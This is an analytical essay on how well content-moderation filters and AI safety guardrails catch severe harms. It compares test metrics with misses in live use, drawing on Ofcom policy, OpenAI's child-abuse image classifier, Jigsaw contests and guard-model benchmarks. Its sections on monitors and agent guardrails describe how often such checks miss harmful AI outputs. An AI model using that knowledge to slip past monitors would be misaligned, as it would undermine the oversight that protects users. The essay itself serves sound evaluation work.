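British policy has focused more on which detection tools services should use. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. It also extends hash matching for known abuse images to more services and recommends hash matching for terrorist content. In May, Ofcom had already finalised a similar measure for intimate images shared without consent. The November measures still have to go through Parliament, and Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on proactive detection of a wider range of harms.

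Misses are harder to count among new images than among known ones. A service can test hash matching by checking how many altered copies of known images the system still recognises. It has no list of new images to check against, so it has to rely on a test set or search through the images its classifier passed.

Before Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist and child abuse content, the Secretary of State must approve and publish minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit tools that meet them. Accreditation would show that a tool had passed a test, but each service would still have to find out how much the tool missed in its own traffic.

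## Which test scores predict what a filter will miss in use?

Counting misses in live traffic takes so many labels that most services choose a filter by its test scores and assume the scores will hold in use. To check that assumption, researchers would need test scores for several filters and a count of the severe items each one missed in use, made without relying on any single filter's flags. No published study seems to have done all of this. For example, the Bluesky audit found a recall of about 22% in use, but it covered one platform's combined system, so it can't show which test score would have predicted that figure.

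### What a direct comparison would take

A service could send the same traffic to several filters and let only one of them act on it. Each filter would need a threshold that gives the same false-positive rate, because otherwise the filter that flagged the most would tend to look best.

The service could rank filters without finding every severe item. It could review everything that at least one filter flagged and work out what share of the severe items in that pool each filter caught. Suppose the pool contains 90 severe items, and three filters caught 75, 60 and 45 of them, or 83%, 67% and 50%. If all three filters missed another 60 severe items, their true recall is 50%, 40% and 30%, but their order and the ratios between them are the same. Ranking filters therefore takes much less reviewing than measuring the recall of any one of them. The method can't reveal a kind of severe item that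 all the filters miss, such as messages that use a new code word for grooming.

A handful of filters would be too few to show whether test scores predict severe recall. The correlation between the two has to reach about 0.88 with five filters, 0.63 with ten and 0.44 with 20 to be distinguished from chance at the usual 95% level. Noise in the counts makes a real correlation harder to detect. With 100 severe items, a recall of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the filters' true recalls have a standard deviation of 4 points, even a test that predicted true recall perfectly would correlate only at about 0.8 with the measured figures.

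### Evidence from filters compared on one test

Karne's comparison of seven monitors is a rough substitute. The misses that matter most in it are harmful requests that the AI model went on to answer, so we can compare each score's ranking of the monitors with their ranking by recall on those requests. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings match, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation.

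The rank correlation is 0.36 for ROC AUC and 0.75 for recall on all harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. This favours recall only weakly, because with seven monitors a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Recall on all harmful requests also has a built-in advantage, since more than half of those requests are the answered ones. All the scores come from the same set of prompts, so they don't show what happens when the traffic changes.

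Ordinary scores look more useful in BingoGuard's test. The models' detection rates on the worst responses (level 4) had a rank correlation of 1 with their rates on level 2, and of 0.71 even with their rates on the mildest responses (level 1). But the models' false-positive rates weren't matched, which may largely explain these correlations.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new classifier of child sexual abuse images. A model card describes how a model was built and how well it works. This one makes it possible to follow a product from test to use, because it covers an offline evaluation, an evaluation on uploaded images, tests by early partners and the choice of the launch version. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any classifier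 of this kind. ROOST makes free safety tools and connected the classifier to one of them at launch, so it isn't a neutral source.

The classifier is meant to find abuse images that nobody has identified before, including AI-generated ones. OpenAI trained and tested it on restricted data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of such material in the US. The test is realistic in that its images are real evidence, but it can't include images that no person or tool has found. Recall on the test may therefore overstate how well the classifier finds material unlike what investigators already know.

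Recall in use can also differ from offline recall when a service's users differ from the children in the test set. The classifier's recall was about 61.3% on abuse images tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, so it missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the images tagged as Black. The table shows how this gap would affect overall recall if recall on all other images were 87%.

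| Share of abuse images tagged as Black | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 85.7% |
| 20% | 81.9% |
| 50% | 74.2% |

Two services could run the same classifier at the same threshold and differ by more than 11 points in recall. The separate figures are worth publishing because a service could use them to make a better, though still rough, forecast for its own traffic. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to. They also expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's police database, to perform differently.

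According to ROOST, the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, and its precision on real traffic can be very different from its precision on the held-out test images. The result for the youngest children is especially worrying because images of their abuse are among the most serious material such a tool has to find.

### What the uploaded images showed

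From a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America adds that the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from OpenAI's estimate and isn't separate evidence. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and find the same number. Precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, would rise from 20% to 38%, a factor of 1.9.

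If the two tools find about the same number of abusive images in these uploads, they have about the same recall, but that recall could be 95% or 40%. Knowing how many of the abusive images both tools found would narrow the range. Suppose each tool found 200 abusive images, and 160 of these were the same. The uploads would then contain at least 240 abusive images, so neither tool's recall could exceed 83%.

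With one more assumption, the overlap also gives an estimate of the total. If the tools find images independently of each other, then

total abusive images = (found by tool 1 × found by tool 2) / found by both

which here is 200 × 200/160, or 250, and puts each tool's recall at 80%. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. Two classifiers that learned from similar images will tend to miss the same ones, though, so the true total is probably higher and recall lower.

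Early partners measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly:

- Reviewers at fal, a platform for AI-generated media, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.
- At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

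The result from fal is a precision figure for the highest scores. invideo AI's result depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier. Only SafetyKit's figure concerns misses, and it covers one type of image. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases, since nine detections out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

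Counts of abuse reports don't show how much a filter misses. ROOST warns that the number of reports reaching child-safety hotlines reflects how much companies detect and report, and could rise as more companies adopt better tools even if the amount of abuse stayed the same. A service that reported more images after it started using the classifier would have good evidence that it was finding more, but it wouldn't know how much it still missed.

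A developer choosing among several candidate filters for launch could run a small version of the missing study, because it has offline scores for all the candidates and can run each one on the same uploads. Publishing both sets of results, including those for the rejected candidates, would show whether the filters ranked in the same order on the uploads as they did offline.

OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent tests of these detection systems. Rebecca Portnoff is leading ROOST's own research into their accuracy, which has begun. Shared tests would give several tools comparable scores for the first time, and researchers could then compare those scores with what each tool misses in use.

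### How OpenAI found rare harms in 2022

OpenAI had faced a similar problem with text. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the filter the company built in 2022 for prompts to its language models. Only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so labelling prompts at random could not have produced enough examples.

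They used active learning, in which a model helps choose the items that people label:

1. Draw a large random sample of real traffic, mask personal information, and score every item with the current filter.
2. Select items in three ways: at random, from those that score above a threshold for some category, and from those that score closest to 0.5, where the filter is least certain.
3. Combine the selected items, adjust their mix to keep them varied, and have people label them.
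4. Retrain the filter on the new labels and start again.

Each round of an experiment scored 500,000 items and selected about 2,000 for labelling. The table compares the share of harmful items in this selection with the share in a random selection.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Expected in 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 vs. 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 1 vs. 13 |
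| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 5 vs. 48 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 5 vs. 85 |

Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful items, depending on the category. However, two of its three selection methods rely on the filter's own scores. If the filter gives a coded threat a score of 0.01, only random selection can find it. Active learning therefore gives a filter more examples of harms it already partly detects, and shows little about what it misses completely.

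Markov and colleagues also checked their raters using F1 rather than raw agreement, because harmful items were so rare. For each category, auditors reviewed ten items that raters had labelled harmful and ten to which the filter gave a probability above 50%. The second group reveals harmful items that raters overlooked, but only those the filter scored above 50%.

### How far scores carry over to new data

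The same project shows how much a filter's score on live traffic depends on its training data. Markov and colleagues trained models on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic. The table gives PR AUC on a validation set from that traffic.

| Category | Public data | Synthetic data added | Labelled traffic added |
|---|---|---|---|
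| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Public data prepared the filter fairly well for sexual content but hardly at all for self-harm. When synthetic examples were added, the self-harm score improved little and the graphic violence score fell. In both categories, most of the gain came when labelled traffic was added. When no labelled traffic was available, a method for learning from unlabelled traffic raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281.

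The scores for the rarest categories may be a poor guide to performance in use. The validation set had about 5,500 items. At the rates reported for user prompts, a random sample of that size would contain about two cases of self-harm and one hateful threat. Either the scores rest on very few examples, or the set contained more harmful items than real traffic does, in which case the PR AUC measured on it wouldn't apply to that traffic.

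A filter's strong and weak categories can also change from one dataset to another. On a public test set, self-harm was the second-best of eight categories for OpenAI's released filter, with a PR AUC of 0.807. On the company's traffic, self-harm ranked sixth for the model trained on all three kinds of data. The rank correlation between the two sets of category scores is 0.64. The comparison is loose because the two models may differ and PR AUC changes with prevalence. Still, a developer who used the public scores to decide which categories needed work would probably have given self-harm too little attention.

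The choice of test set can also change which filter looks better. OpenAI's filter beat Perspective API at detecting violence on OpenAI's public test set, with a PR AUC of 0.737 against 0.520. On threats in Jigsaw's data, Perspective led by 0.749 to 0.614. Each filter did better on labels that followed its own maker's definitions, and the two categories only roughly match. A service that wanted to miss fewer death threats would have chosen a different filter depending on which test it used.

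Newer filters show similar shifts. Tuteliq Detect's recall dropped on text from a third AI model, and UniGuard's threshold did not carry over to new benchmarks without a calibration step.

These results are good evidence that a filter's score on a test often differs from its score on new traffic. They are weaker evidence that the ranking of filters changes, which matters more to a service choosing between them. If new traffic lowered every filter's recall by 20 points, the filter with the highest recall on the test would still have the highest recall in use.

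A filter's test scores often don't hold across languages, and this can go unnoticed. Only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 filter were in a language other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it on those languages. Their reason was that most of OpenAI's traffic was in English. That makes sense if the aim is to raise the average, but a service in another language has no score to go by.

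### What Meta's averages leave unknown

In November 2026, Meta said that its newer moderation AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and finds 10% more violations. These figures describe decisions in use, so they don't need to be extrapolated from a test set to live traffic. But they are averages over every kind of violation, so they don't show whether the AI misses fewer severe ones.

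Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 990 on mild content and 10 on severe content. An AI that made 840 mistakes on mild content and 30 on severe content would make 870 in total. It would make 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall, but three times as many on severe content.

Gains in some languages can offset losses in others in the same way. Suppose 90% of human mistakes are in widely used languages and 10% are in smaller ones. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than humans in the first group and 50% more in the second, its total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times the human total. This is again a 13% reduction, but speakers of the smaller languages are worse off.

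The second claim depends heavily on how much the AI's predecessor or human reviewers were finding. If their recall was r, then finding 10% more violations in the same content reduces misses by

0.1 × r / (1 − r)

| Recall before | Recall with 10% more found | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 80% | 88% | 40% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

The same claim could therefore mean that the AI reduced misses negligibly or removed nearly all of them. It could also mean that users posted more violations, unless Meta compared the AI and its alternative on the same content.

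Complaints by Meta's own employees deserve attention because insiders can notice a kind of failure that an average hides. The complaints can't show how common that failure is, since the cases weren't chosen at random. They also don't contradict an improved average, because an AI can make fewer mistakes overall and still make more of the ones that employees find alarming. Meta could settle much of this by publishing the number of items checked, misses and wrongful removals for each severity level and language.

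### Does better risk prediction make the whole system safer?

Even a score that perfectly predicted a filter's misses would describe only the filter, and what happens next depends on how people or software use its output. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks step by step. Before the agent acts, a second model (or another copy of the same one) predicts whether the action will lead to harm.

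They compared agents that got no predictions, agents that could consult predictions as advice, and agents whose actions the system could block based on the predictions. The first three results columns show how well agents followed safety rules in digital office-type tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last three show the percentage of simulated household tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety.

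| Agent's model | Digital: none | Digital: advice | Digital: blocking | Household: none | Household: advice | Household: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

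Zhao and colleagues stress that relying more on predictions didn't steadily improve safety. That is true of the experiment as a whole, but their title could lead readers to overlook a clear success in digital tasks, where blocking improved safety for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. In the same tasks, advice lowered safety for two of the models. In household tasks, blocking helped only Gemini.

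Blocking also lowered GLM's score for completing digital tasks from 85.7 to 77.3 and made agents process about six times as much text per digital task as they did without predictions.

The researchers then tested the predictions separately by running seven models on recorded actions. As with content filters, overall accuracy could stay fairly high while the models missed many of the risky actions. Predictions also got worse the further ahead the models had to predict.

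When Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the predictions, some safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the warning's content. When they supplied predictions they had verified for the next step, agents still broke safety rules later in the task.

Content moderation has simpler steps than these tasks, and there is little risk of wasting a correct prediction when a filter blocks a message immediately. The risk is greater when flagged messages wait in a review queue. If a filter flags a credible threat within seconds but a moderator reads it ten days later, the threat still counts as caught in the filter's severe recall, although the warning may come too late to protect anyone.

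## How does the choice of metric change which filter is selected?

Developers use metrics throughout development to choose training data, decide when to stop training, tune settings, compare candidates and set the threshold. If one average guides all five decisions, every filter on the final shortlist may share the same weakness on severe content. Switching to a better metric for the final comparison would not bring back versions the developer had already discarded.

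When Chu and colleagues trained one model on three versions of their data, the version that produced the highest F1 also produced the lowest recall, meaning the model missed the largest number of harmful prompts. They would therefore have chosen different training data depending on which metric they used. Yin and colleagues used misses to choose training data for BingoGuard. They first trained a weak filter, then searched a pool of harmful responses for ones it failed to detect and swapped these into the training set. A developer can repeat these steps with each stronger filter.

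During training, developers usually save copies of the filter and keep the one that scores best on validation data. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful chat, selects models by F1 averaged over types of harm, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. Suppose an early copy has an F1 of 0.90 and catches 93% of threats, while a later one has an F1 of 0.91 and catches 88%. The paper's rule would keep the later copy. The paper notes that a filter with a high F1 can still have trouble interpreting context and intent, and suggests evaluating severity separately.

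Tuning a filter raises the same problem. In the voting filter that Lu and colleagues built, each past post has its own threshold for how similar a new post must be before the past post's label counts. They set these thresholds by weighing recall on rule-breaking posts against the false-positive rate on safe ones. This recall pools all levels of risk, so a missed high-risk post lowers it no more than a missed low-risk one.

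Developers comparing finished filters may have little choice of metric, because many commercial services return no scores. Kang and colleagues therefore used F1, recall and false-positive rate at each filter's own threshold. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) relies mainly on weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items, weighted by how many of each the test contains, on the grounds that harmless requests are more common in real use and blocking them annoys users. But in the earlier batch of 10,000 messages, the filter that caught 80 of the 100 harmful ones has a weighted F1 of 0.990, and a filter that flagged nothing would still get 0.985.

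### A bad threshold can make a model look bad

Mazzoni and Failla asked Laya, a model that returns a decision or a probability instead of written text, to label 14,123 social media posts as offensive or normal. Its precision was 72.3%, but its recall was only 6.1%. When they also showed it five similar posts with their labels, precision fell to 48.4%, recall rose to 71.4%, and F1 rose from 11.3% to 57.7%.

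Despite the large apparent improvement in F1, the examples seem mainly to have made Laya flag more posts. About 42% of the posts were offensive, so flagging every post would have given an F1 of 59%. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.0%, slightly below the 58% for flagging nothing.

In a second experiment, Mazzoni and Failla asked Laya for the probability that each post was offensive and flagged those above 50%. Without any examples, recall was 70.1%, so the 6.1% didn't mean that Laya was unable to detect offensive posts. But its ROC AUC was only 0.604, so no threshold would have made it a good filter. Adding examples raised F1 from 57.3% to 59.3%, so a developer who chose by F1 would have kept them. F1 rose because Laya now flagged 97.4% of the posts, while its ROC AUC fell to 0.515, close to chance.

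On posts from Bluesky, a developer who chose by accuracy would have made the opposite error and rejected examples that improved the ranking. The examples raised Laya's ROC AUC from 0.658 to 0.723, but accuracy at the 50% threshold fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. Resetting the threshold might have been enough to correct that drop.

*ExpGuard* (2026) reports a clearer case. The paper introduces a filter of the same name for finance, medicine and law. The table compares four filters on AI responses in those fields.

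| Filter | F1 at its usual threshold | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 92.7% | 64.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 87.2% | 34.0% |
| WildGuard | 77.4% | 64.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 9.3% | 36.3% |

ShieldGemma has a very low F1 score because, at its usual threshold, it missed 94.4% of the harmful responses, though it flagged almost no harmless ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught slightly more harmful responses than Aegis-Guard-D, but it fell behind again at 5%.

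ExpGuard's 15-point F1 lead over WildGuard also disappears at a 1% false-positive rate. At their usual thresholds, ExpGuard flagged 6.8% of harmless responses and WildGuard flagged 1.1%, so much of the difference in F1 came from where their makers had set the thresholds. At a 5% false-positive rate, ExpGuard led 86.6% to 82.0%.

### What Jigsaw's contests rewarded

Jigsaw changed its target with each contest. In 2018, entrants had to give every comment six probabilities, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity-based hate. Their score was the mean of the six ROC AUCs. Jigsaw adopted this metric partway through the contest, after changing the dataset.

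Threats made up a sixth of the score however rare they were, far more weight than a pooled metric would have given them. But the mean could still hide a weakness on a single label. The winning entry scored 0.9885 and another scored 0.9801. The lower-scoring entry could have trailed by about 0.05 on threats alone or by 0.0084 on every label, and the gap between the two scores would have been the same.

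A filter could also have a high ROC AUC but poor recall at low false-positive rates, as Filter Q did. If every threat ranked just below the top 1.15% of non-threatening comments, the ROC AUC for threats would be 0.9885, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be zero.

The 2019 contest tried to stop filters from treating any mention of, say, gay or Muslim people as a sign of toxicity. Its score came from work by Borkan and colleagues (2019) and gave a quarter of the weight to overall ROC AUC. The other three quarters went to ROC AUCs computed for each identity group in three ways:

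- toxic comments that mention the group against harmless ones that mention it
- toxic comments that don't mention the group against harmless ones that do
- toxic comments that mention the group against harmless ones that don't

For each of the three, Jigsaw combined the groups' results with a power mean:

M = [(AUC₁⁻⁵ + AUC₂⁻⁵ + … + AUCₙ⁻⁵) / n]^(−1/5)

The negative exponent pulls the power mean toward the worst group's score. If eight groups have a ROC AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.80, the ordinary mean is 0.933. The power mean is only slightly lower, at 0.924, and still far above the worst group's score. Many entrants responded by giving extra weight in training to comments that mentioned identities.

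This rewarded fairer treatment of harmless comments, but the score no longer reflected severity. Entrants predicted a single probability of toxicity, so a threat counted no more than an insult. The contest that ended in 2022 scored severity again, using pairwise agreement with raters, but it weighted every rating equally. It supplied no training data, so many entrants built their own severity scores from the 2018 labels, giving threats and severe toxicity the largest weights.

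The metric also determined what the filters could output. A 2018 entry gave each comment a separate probability of being a threat, so a service could have set a lower threshold for threats. An entry in the last contest gave each comment a single score, which couldn't distinguish a threat from a very crude insult.

### Do filters change places?

*ExpGuard* also compares 12 filters on five public sets of AI responses. The table shows the average results for seven of them.

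| Filter | F1 | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.8% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| ExpGuard | 78.5% | 55.1% | 30.7% |
| MD-Judge | 78.2% | 58.2% | 31.2% |
| BeaverDam | 71.2% | 48.6% | 28.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.8% | 52.5% | 32.0% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 66.3% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 58.0% | 37.2% | 18.6% |

A different filter scores best on each metric, but the leaders are so close that I wouldn't make much of that. More importantly, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench-Mistral have almost equal F1 scores, yet at a 1% false-positive rate Llama Guard 3 catches seven times as much harmful content. Across all 12 filters, the rank correlation between F1 and recall at that false-positive rate is 0.68, so F1 is informative but far from sufficient.

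Averages over several test sets can hide bigger reversals on individual sets. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, WildGuard had an F1 of 80.8% and Llama Guard 3 had 76.4%. At a 5% false-positive rate, however, WildGuard caught only 11.4% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 62.9%. WildGuard normally flags 41.2% of the prompts that this test labels harmless. These false positives lowered its F1 only slightly because just over half of the prompts were harmful, so even flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 70%.

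WildGuard's poor result may be partly due to the test, whose definition of harm may differ from WildGuard's and whose "harmless" labels may sometimes be wrong. Recall at a low false-positive rate is especially sensitive to labelling errors. With 300 harmless items, a 1% rate allows only three false alarms, so a few mislabelled items with high scores can push the threshold up and sharply reduce recall.

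The chosen rate can matter as much as the choice between F1 and recall. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests detectors on a related task, finding AI outputs that go against developers' intentions. It combines a guard model with two measures of how unusual a text is, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

The table gives the recall of each version.

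| False-positive rate | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.3% | 50.2% |

A different combination wins at each false-positive rate, although all three beat the guard model alone throughout.

Karne found a similar pattern after fine-tuning a guard model in different ways. Two fine-tuned versions caught more harmful requests than the original at every false-positive rate Karne tried. At the strictest setting, the original caught none of 105 requests that the AI model had answered, while the fine-tuned versions caught 47% and 60%. At the loosest, the original caught 68% and the fine-tuned versions caught 98% and 97%. Which fine-tuned version caught more depended on the setting, but one raised about half as many false alarms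 on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which is a better reason to choose it than a small lead in recall at one setting.

In some comparisons, changing the metric doesn't change the winner. On prompts, ExpGuard came first by F1 and at both false-positive rates, on its makers' own test and on average over the public tests. A filter that is much better than its rivals will probably win under any reasonable metric. The metric matters most when the candidates are close, or when one of them gives high scores to a few harmless items.

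Changing the definition of harm can also change the results. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts and responses into five levels of severity and tested filters under three policies. The strict policy counts everything above benign as unsafe, and the loose policy only the top two levels. They reset the thresholds of open models for each policy, yet Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

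Ding and colleagues conclude that existing filters are brittle, but part of the drop in F1 from the strict policy to the loose one may come from the smaller share of unsafe items. Half of their test items are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels, so unsafe items make up 50% of the test under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. A filter with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate under both policies would see its F1 fall from 0.87 to 0.79. The loose policy also requires filters to separate moderate harm from high harm, which is harder than separating harm from ordinary conversation.

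A test can also be too easy to separate the candidates. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses several sets of Bluesky posts, including 1,000 drawn at random and others that Bluesky had already labelled. In the results that Mazzoni and Failla reproduce, four AI models given the full moderation policy all had an F1 of 92% on the labelled posts, but on the random posts F1 ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 to 60% for Gemini 3.5. The random posts better represent what a filter would face, but harmful posts are so rare that chance could explain some of the gap between the models. In the Bluesky audit described earlier, a random sample of the same size contained only 27 harmful posts.

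### How luck can choose the winner

Even with the right metric, the top score among many candidate filters overstates that filter's true performance. Suppose a developer tests 20 filters, each on a separate set of 100 severe items, and every filter has a true recall of 90% on such items. The number of items a filter catches has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 3.

Any one filter has a 5.8% chance of catching at least 95 items. The chance that at least one of the 20 will is 1 − 0.942²⁰, or about 69%. The best score is 95.2% on average, so the developer would expect the winning filter to miss about 5% of severe content, when it really misses 10%.

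The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for picking the best result of 20. For a score of 95 out of 100, it runs from 89% to 98%, but it is calculated as if the developer had tested only one filter. Larger tests reduce the inflation in the best score, which would average less than 92% with 1,000 severe items per filter. Testing every filter on the same items also reduces the inflation if the filters tend to miss the same ones.

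Selection is still worthwhile when filters differ in true recall. If their true recalls had a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 90%, the best of 20 would score about 97% on 100 items and have a true recall of about 94%. The developer would have found a better filter than average but would overestimate its recall by about three points.

The same thing happens at each earlier stage. A developer who keeps the best of 50 saved copies, then tries 20 settings, has many more chances to pick a filter that scored well by luck. Repeated selection can also favour one kind of content over another, as McDermott and colleagues' simulations with PR AUC showed.

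### A procedure for choosing a filter

These problems suggest four steps:

1. **Fix a ceiling on false alarms before looking at any results.** A developer who chooses the ceiling afterwards can, even without meaning to, choose the winner as well. Each filter's threshold then has to keep it below the ceiling on the service's own harmless traffic. A filter that gives only yes-or-no answers and exceeds the ceiling drops out, because the developer can't adjust it.
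2. **Require a minimum recall in each severe category.** This stops a filter from making up for missed grooming by catching more threats or insults.
3. **Rank the remaining filters by expected cost.** Several filters may pass the first two steps, and mild harm and false alarms still matter in choosing between them.
4. **Test the winner on fresh data.** The first three steps favour filters that were lucky on the original test, and a new sample doesn't share that luck.

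Suppose a million items include 10,000 mildly harmful ones, 50 threats to life and 50 grooming messages. A filter must catch at least 90% of the threats and at least 90% of the grooming messages, and it may flag at most 1% of harmless items. Three filters each flag exactly 1%. Missing a mildly harmful item counts as much as 5 false alarms, and missing a threat or grooming message counts as much as 1,000.

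| | Filter C | Filter D | Filter E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on mild items | 92% | 85% | 70% |
| Recall on threats | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Recall on grooming | 60% | 92% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.634 | 0.601 | 0.524 |
| Cost of misses | 26,500 | 13,500 | 18,500 |

Ranking the filters by F1 would put Filter C first, but C fails the minimum for grooming. Ranking by severe recall alone would put E first, but E catches only 2.5 more severe items than D on average and misses 1,500 more mild ones. At these costs, D is the best choice.

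Here the minimum isn't needed to rule out C, because C also has the highest cost. But it would be needed if only 5 of the million items were grooming messages. If grooming were that rare, C's misses would cost 8,500 and D's would cost 9,900, so expected cost alone would select C, even though it misses 40% of grooming.

The main difficulty is finding enough severe examples. If a developer requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall to reach 90%, a filter tested on 50 grooming cases has to catch all 50. A filter with a true recall of 95% would do that only about 8% of the time, so the rule would usually reject a good filter. The developer can collect more cases or accept a less certain result, but should decide which before seeing the scores. If no filter passes even on a large test, the service may need a separate classifier for the weak category, or more reviewers to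 let it raise the ceiling.

Fresh severe examples are just as scarce, so it makes sense to save them for the finalist. In the example with 20 equal filters, the winner would score 90% on average in a second test, instead of 95%. If the finalist fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same examples, they are no longer fresh, and each further attempt makes it more likely that a filter will pass by luck.
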